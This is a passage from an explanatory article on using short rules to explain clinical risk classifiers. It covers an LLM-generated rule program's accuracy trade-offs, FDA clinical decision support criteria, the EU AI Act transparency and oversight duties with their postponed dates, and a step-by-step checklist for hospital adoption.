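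The paper's claim about unbalanced data also needs caution, because the other models had to use a fixed cut-off of 50% probability. When one class outnumbered the other by 50 to 1 in training, MHL was the only method that still recognised more than 40% of both classes on the critical-care data. If 98% of training patients are positive, nearly everyone will exceed a 50% cut-off. Moving the cut-off would be an easy remedy, but the comparison did not allow it.

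MHL makes updates easy to inspect because a reviewer can see which lines changed. Xu and colleagues tested an update on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, by replacing one clinical score with another and providing data from only 40 new patients. The revised program identified more of the positive cases than one written from scratch (89.1% versus 81.2%) but correctly ruled out fewer of the negative ones (28.7% versus 37.0%), and overall accuracy stayed at 59%.

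The choice of language model also affects which errors the program makes. On the depression data, the program from GPT-5.5 found 89.9% of cases but correctly cleared only 19.2% of people without depression. The automatic checks cover the code but not the medical reasons in its comments, which a clinician might mistake for evidence. None of the experiments tested whether clinicians could read the programs, and Xu and colleagues say their retrospective results cannot replace prospective studies in several hospitals.

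One possible safeguard is to restrict the evidence a rule may use. In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) label every variable with its purpose, field of knowledge, biological scale and method of measurement. Software then rejects any rule that uses the wrong kind of evidence, whether a person or a language model wrote it. They demonstrated this on genetic variants, not in live clinical use. For a readmission program, such a check could reject rules that use ward codes. It works less well for rules that only describe a classifier, because the classifier may use the ward code even if the rule doesn't.

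### The US test of independent review

In the United States, much depends on whether the software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from that definition, and the Food and Drug Administration explains how it reads the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is final but not legally binding. To fall outside the definition, software has to meet four criteria:

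- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, which includes single laboratory results.
- It supports a health professional's decision without giving a specific directive.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

For the last criterion, FDA (2026) recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patients and the required inputs, and describe the method, the development data and the validation results in plain language. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected values. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review.

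A short rule covers only part of this. One of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, gives too little detail about its data, and doesn't show which variables influenced the recommendation. A faithful rule would help only with the last defect. The guidance doesn't require an interpretable model, and it doesn't address whether an approximate rule adequately explains a complex model. Printing the rule's precision and exceptions would at least let a physician judge the approximation.

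The readmission classifier is a borderline case for another reason. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for some long-range risk scores, such as mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. But it treats software as a device if the software uses daily measurements to predict hospitalisation for heart failure. A vendor should settle the classifier's status with the FDA before relying on the exclusion. If the classifier is a device, it can still be used, but it comes under the FDA's oversight however clear its rules are.

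### European duties and dates

The EU's AI Act regulates an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The articles that matter most for explanations, in the text adopted in 2024, are these:

| Article | Duty | What a short rule contributes |
|---|---|---|
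| 13 | The system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. Instructions must state its accuracy, limits and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. | Helps to interpret one output, but cannot replace the instructions |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of over-reliance, and disregard or override the output. | Helps if it shows exceptions, but could work against the duty if it makes wrong outputs more convincing |
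| 86 | A person significantly affected by certain decisions may ask for the system's role and the main elements of the decision. | Gives part of the reason, but not how the doctor used the output |

Article 86 applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Annex III includes emergency triage of patients but not medical devices in general, so a patient could not normally use this article to demand an explanation of a readmission score.

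The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028 and to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. A system already on the market before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate provision applies to systems that public authorities use.

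The duties may still change for devices. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* explains that the Omnibus limits some requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection, and that the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the details. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework. Until these changes are settled, existing device law applies, but a vendor can't be sure exactly how Articles 13 and 14 will apply to its product.

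### From checks to a decision

A hospital can work through the following checks in order. It should set the required figures beforehand so that it does not lower the standard after a disappointing result.

| Check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the law allow the intended use, and do staff have time to question the output? | Reject this use |
| 2. On recent local patients, does the classifier predict outcomes better than current practice, in every group? | Restrict it to the groups where it does, or reject it |
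| 3. Is it clearly more accurate than the best readable model? | Use the readable model |
| 4. On fresh cases, are the rules precise enough in every group? | Repair them, or show them only where they hold |
| 5. Are the rules free of conditions that reflect past treatment or local record-keeping? | Query the classifier, and reject it if it relies on them in a harmful way |
| 6. Do staff overrule wrong outputs at least as often with the rules as without? | Keep the rules for audits and off the ward screen |
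| 7. Does a trial show that the planned action helps flagged patients? | Restrict use to a monitored pilot |

The order of the checks matters because a good result on the rules cannot make up for a poor classifier. Twelve patients are too few for the second check, but the rules from those patients show how the fourth check would work on new cases. It would reject "age at least 65, emergency and diabetes, so high", restrict "creatinine at least 1.5, so high" to emergencies, and pass "creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes, so high" to the next check.

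Restricted use can also mean limiting what staff do with the output. A hospital might allow staff to add a clinic visit when the classifier rates a patient "high", but not to cancel one because of a "low" rating. P6 would then receive an unnecessary appointment, while P11, whom the classifier wrongly rated "low", would keep the usual follow-up. The same restriction would have protected the asthma patients, because staff could not have withdrawn intensive care on the basis of a low predicted risk.

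Approval should apply to one version of the classifier at one hospital. The hospital should return to the second check when there is a new version, a new site or a change in how the laboratory measures creatinine. It should remove the old rules from the screen on the day the new version goes live, even if their replacements are not ready.
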